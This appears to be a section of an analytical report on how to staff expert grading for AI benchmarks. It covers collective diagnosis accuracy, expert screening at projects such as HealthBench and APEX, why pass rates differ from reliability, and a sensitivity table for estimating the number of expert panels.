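Adding judges can help more than choosing specialists. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 written cases from an online platform where physicians and medical students practise diagnosis. Each group's list combined its members' separate answers, so members did not have to meet. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were right 62.5 percent of the time, pairs 75 percent and groups of nine 85.6 percent.

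Specialists working on cases in their own field were right 66.3 percent of the time, only slightly more often than individuals from other fields. Pairs of nonspecialists were right 77.7 percent of the time on the same kind of case. This comparison is based on 54 specialists and 166 teaching cases. In contrast, specialists who reread scans after a generalist usually proved right.

The gains also depended on the type of question. When physicians can name any disease, their wrong answers are spread across many diseases, so a correct diagnosis can reach the top of the combined list even if most of the group missed it. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. A majority vote among three people who are each right 62.5 percent of the time would be right only 68 percent of the time on such questions.

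Larger groups are a poor choice when their members differ widely in skill. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, found that groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time, two others are each right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 87 percent of the time, so the employer would do better to let the best judge decide alone.

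Sometimes experts differ in which types of case they judge well. Suppose one grader is right on 90 percent of adults' cases and 70 percent of children's, and the reverse is true of another. If half the cases concern children, both score 80 percent overall, and a test that reports only the total can't distinguish them. Sending each case to the grader who is better at that type would raise accuracy to 90 percent without hiring anyone.

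| Pattern in the test results | Best response |
|---|---|
| Some people score higher on every type of case | Select those people |
| Different people score higher on different types | Route cases by type |
| The same person answers a repeated case differently | Add judges |
| Nearly everyone misses the same cases | Find different expertise or other evidence |

In HealthBench, general leniency explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, so adding judges or routing seems more appropriate than removing harsh or lenient physicians.

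Sending only contentious cases to extra judges would save money, but those cases are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion had an area under the ROC curve of 0.58, only a little better than guessing. A model that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than guessing. Adding judges only when the first two disagree is more practical, although it misses cases where both make the same mistake.

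The best judge to add to a group may be one who makes different errors from the others. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 cases. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician. Physicians also helped the models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and physicians may have less to add to current ones.

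Groups of nonexperts can also replace scarce experts. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, groups of eight were about as accurate as the average expert. Answers that took a person longer than usual did not improve the groups' accuracy, so an employer might discard them before counting votes.

### How AI projects select their experts

Developers of expert-graded AI tests often describe how they chose their experts, but the requirements alone are not enough to calculate the reliable pool. HealthBench involved 262 physicians, of whom 186 gave the grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. The other 76 may have done different work, so 186 out of 262 is not a pass rate. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview,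 a background check, a training course and a quiz.

Other projects use similar filters. *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, used 182 professionals and required a law degree for the legal questions. For finance, it required a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. *ProfBench* (2025) added a test of knowledge and attention to detail, and *Xpertbench* (2026) added an exam and a trial task. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) recruited through Mercor, and candidates had a 30- to 45-minute interview. Those who did well took a paid test of one to two hours, and the project later removed some people for poor work.

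A few projects report how many people they screened and how many they kept. *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026) found 50 eligible software developers, 30 of whom took a test of ten code samples. *AgenticVBench* (2026) screened video professionals. *A Good Talk Does not Look like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) required students to answer seven of ten background questions correctly before rating research videos. *EgoNormia* (2025) tested online workers on judging social behaviour.

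| Project | Screened | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| *AgenticVBench* | About 50 | 20 | About 40% |
| *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* | 35 | 24 | 69% |
| *EgoNormia* | 350 | About 115 | 33% |

Only the first two concern working professionals. Their figures are useful for planning recruitment, since a project with a similar test might need to screen two or three people for each hire.

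### Why a pass rate is not a reliability rate

A pass rate depends on the test and the project's needs as well as on people's accuracy. *AgenticVBench* chose its 20 experts partly to cover four kinds of workplace, so it may have turned away capable people. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, 39 engineers from a network of more than 30,000 contributed tasks, and 17 of them wrote the final 100. Because the benchmark needed only 100 tasks, 17 is not a count of the reliable engineers in the network.

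Retakes, by contrast, can raise the pass rate. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test for AI in finance, medicine and law, required annotators to score 90 percent on a 20-question ethics quiz. Those who failed got study materials and took it again. This is a sensible way to train people, but the share who eventually pass is a poor measure of how many were reliable to begin with.

Some tests also measure a different skill from the one the job requires. The assessment for *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* covered how to write prompts and rubrics, so a high score is only indirect evidence that someone would grade answers correctly.

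Luck can inflate a pass rate too. With the bell curve used above, 8 percent of people are right at least 90 percent of the time, but about 15 percent would score 90 percent or more on a test of 60 items. If the employer knows how often reliable and unreliable people pass, this formula corrects the pass rate:

reliable share = (pass rate − unreliable people's pass rate) / (reliable people's pass rate − unreliable people's pass rate)

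In the earlier example of a ten-item test, 93 percent of the more accurate raters passed and 38 percent of the less accurate ones did. If the screening of software developers had the same error rates, its 53 percent pass rate would imply that (0.53 − 0.38)/(0.93 − 0.38), or about 27 percent, of those tested were reliable. These error rates are only illustrative, and because only 30 people were tested, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 60 percent.

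People who apply may also differ from those who don't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, warns that recruitment can bias the sample of graders. It asks developers to state how many graders they used, what qualified them and how they were recruited. Pool calculations would be much easier if developers also published how many candidates they tested, how many passed, the length of the test and the pass mark.

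### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input of the lymphoma example at a time and leaves the rest as they were. The starting point is 105 panels.

| Input | Range | Panels | Largest result divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bar | 90% to 80% | 28 to 258 | 9.0 |
| Judges per case | 5 to 1 | 63 to 317 | 5.0 |
| Average accuracy on the test | 77% to 83% | 51 to 189 | 3.7 |
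| Share in the right subfield | 10% to 30% | 52 to 158 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 5 to 9 points | 53 to 145 | 2.7 |
| Loss from working conditions | 4 to 0 points | 66 to 158 | 2.4 |
| Headcount | 8,000 to 12,000 | 84 to 126 | 1.5 |

With these ranges, the accuracy bar matters most and the headcount matters least, although suppliers of experts usually advertise headcount. The order depends partly on the ranges, which an employer should replace with its own. Doubling the headcount doubles the reliable pool only if the new experts are as accurate as the existing ones.

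The employer chooses the bar and the number of judges but has to measure the other inputs. Of those, average accuracy has the largest effect, and it takes fairly little testing to estimate for a whole group. Testing 50 randomly chosen lymphoma specialists on 40 gold items each, with a different random set for each person, would estimate the average to within about 3 points. The same scores would give a rough estimate of the spread once the employer subtracts the variation due to luck. The 50 must be a random sample of the specialists, because volunteers may be better or worse than the rest.
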